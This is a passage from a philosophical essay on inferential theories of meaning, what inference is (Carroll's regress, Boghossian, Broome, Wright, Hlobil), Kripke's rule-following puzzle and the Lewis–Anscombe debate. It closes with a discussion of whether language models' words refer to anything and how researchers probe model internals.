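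The alternative is that only some inferences count. Chalmers holds that the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" helps determine what "bachelor" means, whereas the inference to "untidy" does not. He counts inferences that a person could justify without relying on experience. Quine denied that we can separate truths about meaning from other truths in this way, but Chalmers thinks Quine's arguments fail.

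Even so, whether someone can justify an inference without experience seems to depend on its content. If so, we can't use such inferences to explain content until we can pick them out in some other way. Chalmers considers whether they might be those a person finds compelling without relying on any other belief, those she would never give up, or those that feel a certain way to her. He admits that each of these may be an imperfect guide, since some people find prejudices compelling too. He considers this the most serious difficulty for a theory based on what people are disposed to infer, and he is "far from entirely confident" that such a theory can succeed.

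Fodor and Lepore's other main argument is that meanings combine in a way that inferential roles don't. Anyone who understands "brown" and "cow" can understand "brown cow", because the meaning of the phrase depends on the meanings of its parts. But suppose someone believes that brown cows are dangerous, though she doesn't believe this of cows or brown things in general. The inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" is then part of the phrase's inferential role, but it doesn't seem to come from the role of either word. Fodor and Lepore concluded that meanings are not inferential roles.

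The role of "cow" could include what follows from "It's a cow" together with other premises, such as "It's brown". The inference to "dangerous" would then come from the roles of the parts. But this reply makes beliefs about brown cows part of what "cow" means, so it works only if very many inferences count toward meaning. That makes it harder to see how two people could mean the same thing by "cow". If only inferences like the one from "bachelor" to "unmarried" count, the problem about brown cows goes away, but the theory then needs the distinction that Quine rejected.

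### The same pattern in a circuit

An electrical AND-gate matches the four combinations we worked out for the word "and", but nobody would say the circuit is thinking "and".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this example against the idea that language models get meaning from structure alone. *Meaning without reference in large language models* argues that models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because meaning comes from how internal states relate to one another. Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant for the sake of argument that Gentzen's rules determine the meaning of "and" and that a model's text conforms to them. But they argue that the rules give "and" its meaning only if P and Q stand for things that can be true or false. In a circuit, P and Q stand for voltages, and in their view a model's sentences don't express anything true or false either.

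An inferentialist can reply that the circuit doesn't have the role of "and", because Gentzen's rules concern what a thinker accepts and the circuit doesn't accept anything. When someone accepts "It's raining and it's cold", she takes both an umbrella and a coat. The sentences she joins with "and" have their own roles, which connect them with what she sees and does. The circuit therefore shows that the rules for "and" can't create meaning in isolation, but it doesn't show that a whole system of inferences, perceptions and actions can't. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion about language models relies on their separate argument that models have no intentions and so don't say anything that could be true or false.

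Much larger patterns can also leave content open. Suppose we exchange "east" and "west" in everything that people say, along with "sunrise" and "sunset" and any other related words. All the inferences, including the one about Pittsburgh and Princeton, are still good. The pattern of inferences among sentences therefore doesn't determine which direction "east" stands for. Presumably it stands for the direction it does because people watch the sun come up and call that direction "east", which is one of Sellars's moves from perception into language. A theory that counts only moves within language can't use this answer. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, concludes that language models have both inferential and referential semantics.

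### Chalmers's two tiers

Chalmers accepts that inference alone can't connect thought to the world, since it connects one state of mind with another. He proposes a theory with two tiers of concepts. A few basic concepts, perhaps including those of colour, space, time and consciousness, get their content mainly from something other than inference. The rest get theirs from inferences that connect them with the basic ones.

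Philosophers have never found a definition of knowledge that has no counterexamples, but most people can say whether someone knows something once they hear enough about the case. Chalmers suggests that their judgements follow from simple inferences, some of which override others. If a claim is false, or a person doesn't believe it, then she doesn't know it. If it is true and she has good reason to believe it, then normally she knows it. But if her belief depends on a falsehood, she doesn't know it. Suppose a woman looks at a stopped clock at a moment when it happens to be right. She has a true belief about the time and a good reason for it, but her belief depends on the false assumption that the clock is running. The last inference overrides the one before it, so she doesn't know the time. Enough inferences of this kind would sort nearly all possible cases into knowledge and ignorance, and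 Chalmers holds that this gives the concept its content.

The two tiers also help with a puzzle of Kripke's. A person has added only a limited number of pairs of numbers, and she makes mistakes, so all of her sums might fit a strange function that matches addition for small numbers but gives 5 for large ones. Chalmers answers that we can define addition using more basic concepts, such as the next number after a given one. This answer seems only to move the puzzle, because we can still ask what makes her concept of the next number apply correctly to numbers she has never considered.

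Chalmers doubts that causes or biological functions can fully explain the content of the basic concepts. He thinks some of these concepts may depend on acquaintance, a direct awareness of things like colours and one's own experiences. Acquaintance, he thinks, may be a basic kind of intentionality. He also concedes that talk of "inference" and "judgement" already presupposes that thoughts are about things. His theory therefore explains how a thinker who already has some contents could acquire many more, but it leaves original intentionality largely unexplained.

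### Whether the community needs thoughts to begin with

Brandom is more ambitious because he wants to explain conceptual content by a social practice rather than by other contents. The meaning of Anna's words depends partly on how other people treat her. That meaning is not derived in the way a road sign's is, as long as no one outside the community has to interpret its practice. But to keep track of Anna's commitments, Ben seems to need the thought that she is committed to the yacht's being in the harbour. If he needs that thought first, the practice can't be the source of his ability to think.

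Brandom answers that keeping track is a skill, which people can exercise without having thoughts about it. We can imagine a simple form of this skill in the vervet monkeys. Suppose they stop fleeing at the calls of one monkey that has often called when there was no eagle. They seem to have taken away her authority without having any thoughts about authority.

But the monkeys may only have learned that her calls no longer indicate eagles. They have withdrawn an entitlement only if her earlier calls were incorrect, not just useless to the others. Chalmers reports that Brandom and others think such norms can exist without depending on content, but says he isn't sure he understands the view well. If the norms depend on how members of a community are disposed to treat one another, the problem of bad reasoning returns, because a whole community can be disposed to accept a bad inference.

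Brandom also argues that an outsider who takes a community's members to be making assertions must track their commitments just as they do, and that she tests her interpretation by how fluently she can converse with them. This makes it difficult to say what made their sounds assertions before she arrived. Dennett would see no problem here, but anyone who believes in original intentionality will suspect that the outsider's own understanding is what makes the sounds count as assertions.

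On Millikan's theory, a monkey's call can be incorrect even if no one judges it to be. Earlier calls helped the monkeys by occurring when there was an eagle, so a call may be supposed to occur only then. Brandom could add that creatures have concepts only once they start to ask one another for reasons. His theory would then explain what is special about human thought, but animals that never drew an inference would already have had states that were about things and could be wrong about them.

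## Drawing an inference and being caused to believe

Even if frogs and monkeys can have states that are about things without reasoning, reasoning may require more than a causal link between states. The man who trips over a wet umbrella and hits his head infers nothing, although his belief about the umbrellas both supports and causes his belief about the rain. Perhaps a woman who does infer rain from wet umbrellas differs from him because she also accepts that the umbrellas support her conclusion. A dialogue by Lewis Carroll shows why this acceptance can't be just another premise.

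### Carroll's regress

In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895), Achilles writes down part of a proof from Euclid:

- A: If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of a certain triangle are each equal to a third line.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't yet accept that Z must be true if they are. Achilles asks him to grant this, and he does, as long as Achilles writes it down:

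- C: If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts A, B and C, but asks why he must accept Z. Achilles needs him to grant D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. When Achilles protests that logic would take the Tortoise "by the throat", the Tortoise has him write that down too, as E. Months later Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

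Each added sentence is true, but it is only another premise, and someone still has to draw Z. A reasoner therefore needs a readiness to move from premises to a conclusion, as well as the premises themselves. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, concluded that learning to infer "is learning to do something". But people do many things without reasoning, so we still need to know what distinguishes inferring from the other things they do.

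### The taking condition

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, starts with someone who remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. He argues that even a more direct causal link between the beliefs would not be enough to make this an inference. A depressive's thought "I am having so much fun" might always immediately cause him to think that there is so much suffering in the world. He hasn't inferred the second thought from the first.

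Boghossian thinks the depressive doesn't meet the taking condition, because he doesn't take his having fun to support the claim about suffering. The condition also explains why nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. Even someone who didn't mind being irrational couldn't do it, because without a proof she can't see the axioms as supporting the theorem.

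It is hard to say what this taking is. If it is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, it may be too sophisticated for children. Luke, a child playing hide-and-seek, sees Drew's bicycle against a tree. He thinks that Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so Drew must be behind the hedge. This looks like reasoning, though Luke may have no concept of a premise or of support.

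A simpler belief would be that if it rained last night, and the streets are wet if it rained, then the streets are wet. This belief has the same form as Carroll's C. Treating it as a premise starts the regress. If it is a background belief instead, we have to say how that differs from a premise. The difference seems to be that the thinker bases her conclusion on the premise and not on the background belief, but basing a conclusion on something is what we were trying to explain.

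An intuition that the conclusion follows would avoid some of these problems, since an intuition isn't a belief and doesn't need a justification. Nes similarly suggests in *Sense of Natural Meaning in Conscious Inference* that a person who consciously infers has a sense that one thing means another, in the way smoke means fire. But Boghossian doesn't see how an intuition could justify the conclusion unless the thinker inferred something from it.

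Taking the premises to support the conclusion might instead be only a disposition to believe the conclusion when one believes the premises. This avoids the regress, but the depressive has such a disposition too, and Boghossian objects that it "will just look like regular causation".

### Following a rule blindly

Boghossian's own answer is that to infer is to follow a rule. The rule here is modus ponens, which permits us to infer Q from P and "if P then Q". This would explain why someone who can draw the conclusion about wet streets can also draw one of the same form about a subject she barely understands.

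But following a rule can seem to involve inference. Suppose a man follows the rule of answering every email at once. He notices that an email has arrived, recalls what the rule requires, and concludes that he must answer now. If following a rule always requires an inference, and inference always requires following a rule, each step would require another before it, without end, and nobody could do either. Boghossian thinks that attributing the process to unconscious parts of the brain either restarts this regress or leaves out the fact that reasoning is something a person does.

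In earlier work he said that people must follow some rules "blindly", without a further belief that they should. He now adds that we may have to accept rule-following as basic and stop trying to analyse it. He suggests that reasoning may then be as hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world as consciousness. He also drops his earlier view that we have the concept "if" because we reason by modus ponens. If reasoning works on contents, he argues, a word's content must explain its role in inference, rather than the reverse.

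This stops the regress, but it gives us no way to tell which creatures or machines follow rules. Other philosophers have tried to say more.

### Broome: when a step seems right

Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, thinks that a disposition can be enough for following a rule if it is complex. A person who follows a rule is disposed both to take a certain step and to find that it seems right relative to the rule. Broome mainly means that she recognises that the step could be corrected, not that she has a special feeling. Asked for nine sixes, she may answer "54" without thinking. She could check this by subtracting 6 from 60, and if she got something else, her answer would no longer seem right. If someone had asked her to pick a number at random, there would have been nothing to check.

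This separates reasoning from the depressive's thoughts, at least if he treats nothing as a check on whether his gloomy thought follows from the cheerful one. It also allows for bad reasoning, since a step can seem right and be wrong. And it doesn't require the reasoner to think about reasons. A child who avoids stepping on lines in the pavement follows a rule, even if he sees no reason to avoid them.

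In *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, Hlobil objects that seeming right is too weak. Someone can know that two lines are equal while they look unequal to her, and she isn't being irrational. But it would be absurd for her to say, "It rained last night; therefore the streets are wet, but that's a bad inference." So inferring commits her to the inference in a way that a mere seeming doesn't. Broome could say that seeming right amounts to believing the step is right, but he would then face the regress that threatens accounts requiring such a belief.

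### Wright: inference without taking

Crispin Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, proposes dropping the taking condition. His argument applies to any state, conscious or not, that is supposed to control an inference by representing it as good. If the state represents a general rule, the thinker has to apply the rule to the particular case, which takes another inference. If it represents only this one inference, we have to explain how she came to be in that state. She can make endlessly many inferences of the same form, so she would need endlessly many such states, and it seems she could get them only by inferring them from something general.

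Wright holds that a person infers a conclusion if she accepts it for the reason that she accepts the premises. She doesn't also have to approve the step from one to the other. He compares this with ordinary action. A woman wants a beer, believes there is some in the fridge, and goes to the kitchen. Her desire and belief explain why she went, and she didn't need to think they gave her a good reason to go.

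She also did not follow a rule of doing what she believed would satisfy her desires. If she regularly failed to act on such desires and beliefs when nothing stopped her, we would have no grounds for saying that she had them. Wright thinks basic rules of inference work the same way. If someone claimed to accept "If it rained, the streets are wet", but never concluded from rain that the streets were wet, we would doubt that she accepted it.

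This account lets Luke reason about the bicycle without having any thoughts about reasoning. But Wright admits that it has trouble with fallacies. Many people reason that if it rained, the streets are wet; it didn't rain; so the streets aren't wet. This is an inference, though a bad one, and nobody has to make it to count as having the beliefs involved. Wright also leaves unexplained what it is to believe something for a reason, and he doubts that we can explain it in naturalistic terms.

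In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies also rejects the condition, arguing that it can't plausibly account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we get by inference. Hlobil replies to Wright that without the condition, it is unclear why the woman can't sensibly call her inference bad while she makes it, since she need not approve of it in any way.

### Hlobil: inferring as a single act

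Hlobil's own answer, in *Inferring by Attaching Force* (2019), is that inferring is simply taking premises to support a conclusion. He compares it to judging, which is simply taking something to be true. When Mia judges that it is raining, she doesn't make a second judgement that this is true. He says that a person who infers attaches "inferential force" to a whole argument, so that if she believes the premises, she also believes the conclusion.

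He argues that taking can't be a belief, because one person can pass a belief to another by telling her something. The mathematician G. H. Hardy once told Srinivasa Ramanujan that he had taken a taxi with a dull number, 1729. Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). Suppose Ramanujan saw in one step that this followed, and told Hardy so. Hardy could then have used Ramanujan's word as an extra premise, but he couldn't have made Ramanujan's one-step inference.

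If inferring a conclusion and taking the premises to support it are the same act, nobody has to justify the taking first, so Carroll's regress doesn't start. The account also explains why it is absurd to infer something and call the inference bad, much as it is absurd to judge something and call it false. But it describes what inferring commits a person to, and explains little about what has to happen in her to create that commitment. It may be closer than it first appears to Boghossian's view that rule-following is basic. It at least suggests checking whether a thinker tends to reconsider her inferences when she comes to believe that they are bad.

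### Why 68 + 57 should be 125

Boghossian and Broome both assume that there is a fact about which rule a person follows. Saul Kripke questioned this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose Mia has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus", which Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, quotes from Kripke:

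x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her past answers fit both functions. She could say that she learned to add by counting two heaps of marbles together, but the sceptic can reply that by "count" she also meant something odd, which differs from counting only when either heap has 57 marbles or more.

Her disposition to say "125" doesn't settle which function she means. Her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to read in a lifetime, but addition is defined for all numbers. She is also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit. If she meant whatever function fits her dispositions, even these answers would count as correct. This is the disjunction problem again, applied to wrong sums.

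Broome suggests that an answer is right, relative to a rule, if it would generally keep seeming right when the person checked it. This accounts for an occasional slip, but not a mistake Mia would repeat every time she checked. Philip Pettit's *Broome on reasoning and rule-following* concludes that Broome's account doesn't answer the problem.

Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about Mia alone makes it true that she means addition. We say that she does when her answers agree well enough with other people's. The same doubt applies to inference, because her past reasoning fits both modus ponens and a rule that departs from it in arguments too long for her to follow.

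### Ross: no physical process adds

James Ross used Kripke's example to argue that thought is not wholly physical:

1. Some thinking, such as adding or reasoning by modus ponens, has one definite form, even in a single case.
2. No physical process has one definite form rather than another that is incompatible with it.
3. Therefore, some thinking is not wholly a physical process.

In support of the second premise, Ross considers a function that matches addition until some date after the universe has probably ended, and then gives answers that are too large by 1. Nothing a calculator displays will show that it is computing addition and not this function. Even if the calculator ran for ever, its answers wouldn't settle which function it computes, because another function might differ from addition only for numbers the calculator was never given. Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact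 about which function the machine computes. Ross, who says that it "adds the way puppets walk", concludes that it computes neither.

Ross supports the first premise by arguing that valid reasoning has a form that never leads from truths to a falsehood, and that Mia's thinking wouldn't be valid if it only approximated that form. Wein (2013), in *Purity of Form and Function*, sees no good reason to think that logical thinking needs such "pure forms". Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, defends Ross and traces the argument to Aristotle and his medieval followers.

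The physical facts about a calculator include its internal structure as well as its answers. Suppose a machine adds column by column, with parts that combine two digits and carry a 1 when necessary. To compute quus, it would need some part that responded to whether a number was 57 or more. If we open the machine and find no such part, we have good reason to say it isn't computing quus. Its structure also largely determines what it would do with numbers that nobody enters.

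Ross can answer that the machine's physical structure also determines what it does when it runs out of digits, overheats or wears out. To say that the machine is adding, we have to set those results aside as breakdowns, and physics doesn't classify them that way. This answer has some force, because a naturalist, who thinks that nature is all there is, needs to assume that something natural separates correct working from breakdown. Millikan's functions might do so, though a sceptic will say that the history of selection behind them also fits more than one rule.

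However, the first premise is no easier to defend. Mia's brain also tires and wears out, so according to Ross something non-physical must make her thought a case of addition. But calling a state non-physical doesn't explain how it settles the answer for numbers she has never considered, and Kripke's sceptic could raise his question about it too. Ross's main reason for thinking something settles the answer is that we plainly do add. A naturalist can agree that we add and conclude that physical things can add.

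She could also say that validity belongs to arguments, not to processes in people's heads. On this view, Mia reasons validly if what goes on in her fits a valid argument well enough. She would then have to accept that nobody's thinking has a perfectly exact form. Ross finds that intolerable, but it seems no worse than accepting that nobody has ever drawn a perfect circle.

### Lewis and Anscombe

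C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, argued in a chapter of *Miracles* (1947) that naturalism refutes itself. In Lewisiana's summary of the chapter, naturalists hold that "irrational causes" ultimately determine every event. But we don't trust a belief once we learn that it has an irrational cause, such as a blow to the head. If all beliefs have such causes, we shouldn't trust any of them, including the belief in naturalism.

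The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied to Lewis at the Oxford Socratic Club in February 1948. One of her criticisms, according to Ebadi and Emdadi Masuleh's *Critical Reread of a Debate*, was that he confused irrational causes with non-rational ones. A delusion is an irrational cause of belief, while the firing of a nerve cell is neither rational nor irrational. As *C.S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism, part 5* (2013) explains her point, we know that some non-rational causes mislead us because we have observed those causes at work, and it doesn't follow that all of them do.

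She also argued that an explanation can be "full" only as an answer to a particular question. If someone asks what happened in Mia's brain before she came to believe that it had rained, a complete answer might mention only nerve cells. A question about Mia's grounds has a different answer, that the streets were wet. To judge Mia's reasoning, we check whether her conclusion follows, whatever went on in her brain. According to Internet Infidels, the core of the reply is to ask why one process couldn't be both the working of natural causes and a logical argument.

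Lewis accepted many of Anscombe's criticisms, according to Peter van Inwagen, and rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition. The new version depends on a distinction between two senses of "because". "The street is wet because it rained" gives a cause, and "It must have rained, because the street is wet" gives a ground. Lewis now argued that a belief is knowledge only if its ground helps to explain why the person holds it, and that if physical causes fully explain the belief, the ground has no part in the explanation. Anscombe later acknowledged that the new version was an improvement.

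*The Second Edition of Miracles* (2013) reports Lewis's comparison with hearing, in which a ringing in someone's ears is not hearing if a bad cold fully explains it. But physical causes may also fully explain the experience of someone who hears a bell, and one of those causes is the bell. So a full causal explanation rules out hearing only if it leaves out the sound. A naturalist can likewise say that a full explanation of Mia's belief would include the wet street. This reply is harder to make about the fact that one thing follows from another, because that fact isn't an event and can't set off a nerve cell.

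Victor Reppert, a philosopher who has developed Lewis's argument, says that if brain states cause one another only through their physical properties, a belief's content makes no difference to what it causes. Nobody, then, would ever accept a conclusion because the premises support it. Anscombe's distinction between two questions doesn't fully answer him. The man whose blow to the head made him believe that it is raining might be able to list excellent grounds for his belief, but they aren't why he holds it.

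### What a naturalist has to assume

One reply is that beliefs are brain events, so if a brain event causes a conclusion, a reason causes it. Pints with Jack (2023) attributes a reply of this kind to a critic of Lewis named Johnson. But even if beliefs are brain events, their content might play no part in what they cause. If a heavy book about glass falls through a window, it breaks the glass because it is heavy, not because of what it is about. The naturalist also has to assume that beliefs have their effects partly because of their content.

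Fodor's view that the mind is a kind of computer offers an explanation. A machine that responds only to the shapes of symbols can still go from truths to truths if differences in shape correspond to differences in logical form. This explanation works only if the symbols already have contents and there is a fact about which rule the machine follows. Kripke and Ross deny that there is such a fact.

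Dretske's account of how content explains behaviour appeals to how a brain came to be connected as it is, so the support that premises give a conclusion has a part in the explanation. Suppose a child's brain came to move from P and "if P then Q" to Q because moves of this form had led to true beliefs, and true beliefs had helped her. The moves led to true beliefs because the conclusions followed from the premises, so the fact that such conclusions follow helps explain why she now draws one. The naturalist has to assume that explaining how a person acquired a habit of thought also explains the particular belief it produces today. This seems reasonable for a simple habit like modus ponens, but it is less clear when someone sees for the first time that an unfamiliar kind of argument is valid.

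### A program that never accepts an invalid step

Mathematicians use proof checkers, programs that examine proofs line by line. A very short proof might go like this:

1. It rained.
2. If it rained, the street is wet.
3. The street is wet. (From 1 and 2, by modus ponens.)

The checker tests whether line 2 consists of "if", then line 1, then line 3, and accepts the step if it does. It would reject a step from a wet street to rain. If the program and the hardware have no faults, it never accepts an invalid step.

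The checker avoids the regress raised by Carroll's Tortoise because modus ponens is built into the program rather than written as a line in the proof. If a programmer deleted the rule and added the line "If lines 1 and 2 are true, line 3 is true," the checker would reject line 3, however many such lines she added. A mechanism can therefore supply the step from premises to conclusion that Achilles' notebook lacked, so the regress doesn't by itself show that inference requires a mind.

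Boghossian would deny that the checker infers anything, since it believes neither premise and isn't trying to find anything out. He quotes Pettit's argument that simple robots can't reason because they have no attitudes about how propositions are related, such as whether one follows from another. The checker is an awkward case for Pettit, because all it does is sort steps by whether they follow. Pettit can reply that it only compares strings of characters, and would accept the same steps whatever "It rained" meant. If so, the checker mainly lacks content, and a theory of inference doesn't explain how it could get any.

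Broome's test is easier to meet. A proof checker could run every proof twice and withdraw its approval if the results differed, much as a person drops an answer that fails a check. Broome says that seeming right either consists in a complex disposition or shows itself in one. If it consists in one, a programmer could probably build it, and Broome would have to exclude the checker because it has no beliefs. Wright would exclude it for the same reason. Its perfect record wouldn't make it count as inferring, since people who often commit fallacies still infer, and do so for reasons.

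Hlobil's point about absurd inferences suggests a more revealing test. Suppose someone adds the premise "The step from lines 1 and 2 to line 3 is a bad one." The checker will keep the premise and still accept line 3, whereas a person who believed the premise would feel she had to give something up. A programmer could make the checker stop whenever such a sentence appeared, but that would be one more rule about strings of characters unless the sentence also affected what the machine did elsewhere, as a person's doubt about her reasoning does.

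The checker is evidence both for and against Lewis's argument. Physical causes explain everything it does, yet mathematicians trust it to find mistakes they have missed. So Anscombe was right that non-rational causes needn't make a result untrustworthy. Lewis could answer that mathematicians trust the checker because its programmers reasoned well when they wrote it. A naturalist will say that natural selection and learning did for the brain what the programmers did for the checker. In the revised chapter, Lewis replied that selection could improve a creature's responses without turning them into insight. The checker seems to have excellent responses and no insight, but it is only one machine, and nobody designed it to have beliefs or to revise them.

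## Whether a language model's words refer to anything

A proof checker would accept the same steps whatever "It rained" meant, which is harmless because the mathematicians who use it know what their symbols mean. A language model also works on strings of characters, but people ask it questions and often believe the answers. Suppose a model prints the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." If "Peano" refers to the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, the sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. If the name refers to nobody, the sentence is neither true nor false.

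### The octopus on the cable

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no system can learn meaning from text alone. In their best-known example, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and replies in that islander's place.

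The octopus manages small talk easily. When the other islander describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, the octopus can reply with general praise. But one day a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything, so it can't give useful advice.

Current models would have no trouble with the bear, because their training text includes plenty of advice about bears. If the example was meant to show that a system trained on text will give itself away, it is out of date. Bender and Koller define meaning, as Lederman and Mahowald explain, as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. Their main claim was that a system with only the expressions, and no contact with the things people talk about, can't learn that relation. Better answers don't refute this claim, and *Anthropomorphism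 in the age of Large Language Models* warns that improved performance may only strengthen the impression of a mind behind the words.

But the octopus argument is about what a system can learn, and a word might refer to something even if the system that produces it has never learned what. A photocopier, for example, has learned nothing about Shakespeare, but the name "Shakespeare" on a copy it makes can still refer to him.

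### Inheriting a name

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways the sentence about Peano might appear. In one, ants crawling through sand happen to trace it, and in the other, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts it. Luke has said something false about Peano, but the ants' trail isn't about anyone.

Luke had never heard of Peano until he read an article consisting of that one mistaken sentence. His only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel, and he couldn't tell the two men apart. So neither his knowledge nor his experience can explain why his word refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen give the explanation that Kripke and Putnam made standard, which is that Luke got the name from people whose use of it leads back, through earlier speakers, to Peano.

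If engineers trained a model on the same article, its "Peano" would have the same history. People who object that models have access only to the form of words overlook this, because the words in the training text already have referents, whether or not the models can discover them. Mandelkern and Linzen think the model's "Peano" refers to Peano if the model belongs to a community that uses the name for him, but they leave open whether it belongs to one.

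They do argue that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. They imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with anyone is through a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Most people would probably accept that Izzy had joined our linguistic community and was referring to Peano. But we also assume that Izzy wants to get out, and this may be why we count him as one of us. So the case doesn't show that something with no wants or intentions could join in the same way.

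Kripke thought that a person who learns a name from another speaker must intend to use it for the same thing that speaker did. If Luke names his pet aardvark "Peano" because he likes the sound, he isn't talking about the mathematician when he calls the aardvark. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, since children use names successfully without being able to say anything about linguistic communities. They leave open whether a language model could have even this slight intention.

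Other philosophers have tried to explain reference without the intention. According to Millière and Buckner, Koch (2025) argues that a model's design can replace it, because engineers build models to reproduce past patterns of use, and this keeps a name attached to its old referent. Pepp (2025) holds that mechanical repetition is enough, and that human speakers don't need the intention either.

Both proposals have difficulty with the aardvark. Suppose a user types, "My aardvark is called Peano. What should Peano eat?" and the model outputs, "Peano should eat termites." The name in the answer seems to refer to the aardvark, though nearly all its uses in the training text referred to the mathematician. Koch and Pepp could say that the model has inherited the name from the user this time. But then something has to determine which of the two histories a particular use of "Peano" continues, and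 for Kripke that was the speaker's intention.

If the model's "Peano" does inherit its reference, the word's meaning is derived, because it depends on people having used the name for Peano. The same is true of the word in Luke's message, but Luke also has a thought about Peano, and the history of the name doesn't show that the model has one. Millière and Buckner report that Borg (2025) credits a model's words with content but denies that the model has original intentionality.

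### Where the information came from

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that theories of reference devised for people shouldn't be applied unchanged to machines. On their account, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye present it, a name is associated with a file of information and refers to whatever object was the dominant causal source of that information, even if some of it is false. A model can meet this condition without having intentions. Its word "Peano" refers to Peano if he was the main source of the information associated with that name in its training data.

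This can give a different answer from the history of the name. Suppose a careless editor swapped the names "Gödel" and "Peano" in hundreds of articles about Gödel, and most of what the model stored under "Peano" came from these articles. The name's history would still go back to Peano, but the dominant source of the information would be Gödel. Luke's case suggests that the history of the name matters more, because his message is about Peano even though the one thing he has read under that name is about Gödel's proof.

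Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many people share a name. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has stored under "Muhammad", the theory implies that the model refers to the boxer even when it gives another Muhammad his credit score. They assume that a model has only one vector for the name, but this is true only of the model's input.

Their deeper objection is that most effects don't represent their causes. Peano's life had effects on the paper in library books and on the weights of a network, but that alone doesn't make the weights carry information about him in the sense needed for representation. If something else did, their content could be original, because they would have it without anyone interpreting them. It wouldn't matter that the information had come through other people's writing, because everything Luke believes about Peano came that way too, and we don't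 say that his thoughts have only borrowed content.

### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols inside a computer could mean anything apart from people's interpretations of them. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters, and nothing in the dictionary connects them to the world. This became known as the symbol grounding problem. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that language models face a version of this problem, even though they compute with vectors shaped by training rather than symbols chosen by programmers.

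Mollo and Millière think much of the debate confuses several things called grounding. A representation may be connected with sensory or motor representations, or with other words. Speakers may adjust their use of a word until they understand one another, or a program may link a word to a database. None of these guarantees a connection between the name "Peano" and the man himself, which Mollo and Millière call referential grounding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

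Their proposed solution requires that an internal state stand in the right causal and informational relation to something in the world, and that a history of selection have given the state the function of carrying that information. The second condition comes from theories like Dretske's and Millikan's, and is meant to allow for error.

Text can supply the causal relation, because what people have written about Peano depends partly on what he did. Where the function could come from is less obvious. If most of the articles about Peano repeated Luke's mistake, a network pretrained on them would repeat it too. Pretraining takes no account of truth, so by its standard the network would have made no error.

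In later training, people also grade answers for factual accuracy. Suppose an internal state leads a model to give 1858 as the year of Peano's birth, and graders reward the answer because it is correct. Training then strengthens the state's influence on answers because of the information it carries about Peano. If the state later leads the model to print 1906, the year Gödel was born, it has failed to perform its function. According to Mollo and Millière, a model trained in this way can have states whose meaning is its own, even if it has never processed an image. They do not claim that the model understands anything or knows what it means.

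Graders, however, reward the sentences they believe. If they all shared Luke's mistake, training would favour the false sentence about Peano as strongly as if it were true. So the state might seem to have the function of matching the graders' opinions of Peano rather than the facts about him. Mollo and Millière could reply that graders are mostly right about dates of birth, and that the facts explain why they hold those opinions. But where their opinions are wrong, graders have still rewarded the sentences that match them. This is close to Fodor's objection that a child's lessons fix a meaning only with the help of the teacher's intentions.

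Lederman and Mahowald also object that even base models, which have had no human feedback, produce text that seems meaningful. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) likewise thinks that later training mainly controls a model's output and changes its representation of language little. These points may be compatible with Mollo and Millière's theory. A base model's "Peano" could have a derived meaning because people used the name in the training text, while the network's internal states acquire original content only later, if at all.

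The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod appeals to Millikan's view that public words have functions too. The name "Peano", for example, is still in use because it has helped people talk about Peano. Grindrod argues that a model's words can be meaningful because they belong to an existing language, even if the model's internal states lack the kind of content that thoughts have. This meaning would be derived, because it would depend on the people who speak the language.

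### What researchers can find inside a model

Experiments can address part of this question. Millière and Buckner describe how researchers test whether a model represents something, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In "The keys to the cabinet", the next verb should be "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Researchers first train a small program, called a probe, to tell from the network's internal activity whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activity carries that information. When researchers then remove the information, the network starts to choose the wrong verb, which shows that it was using the information.

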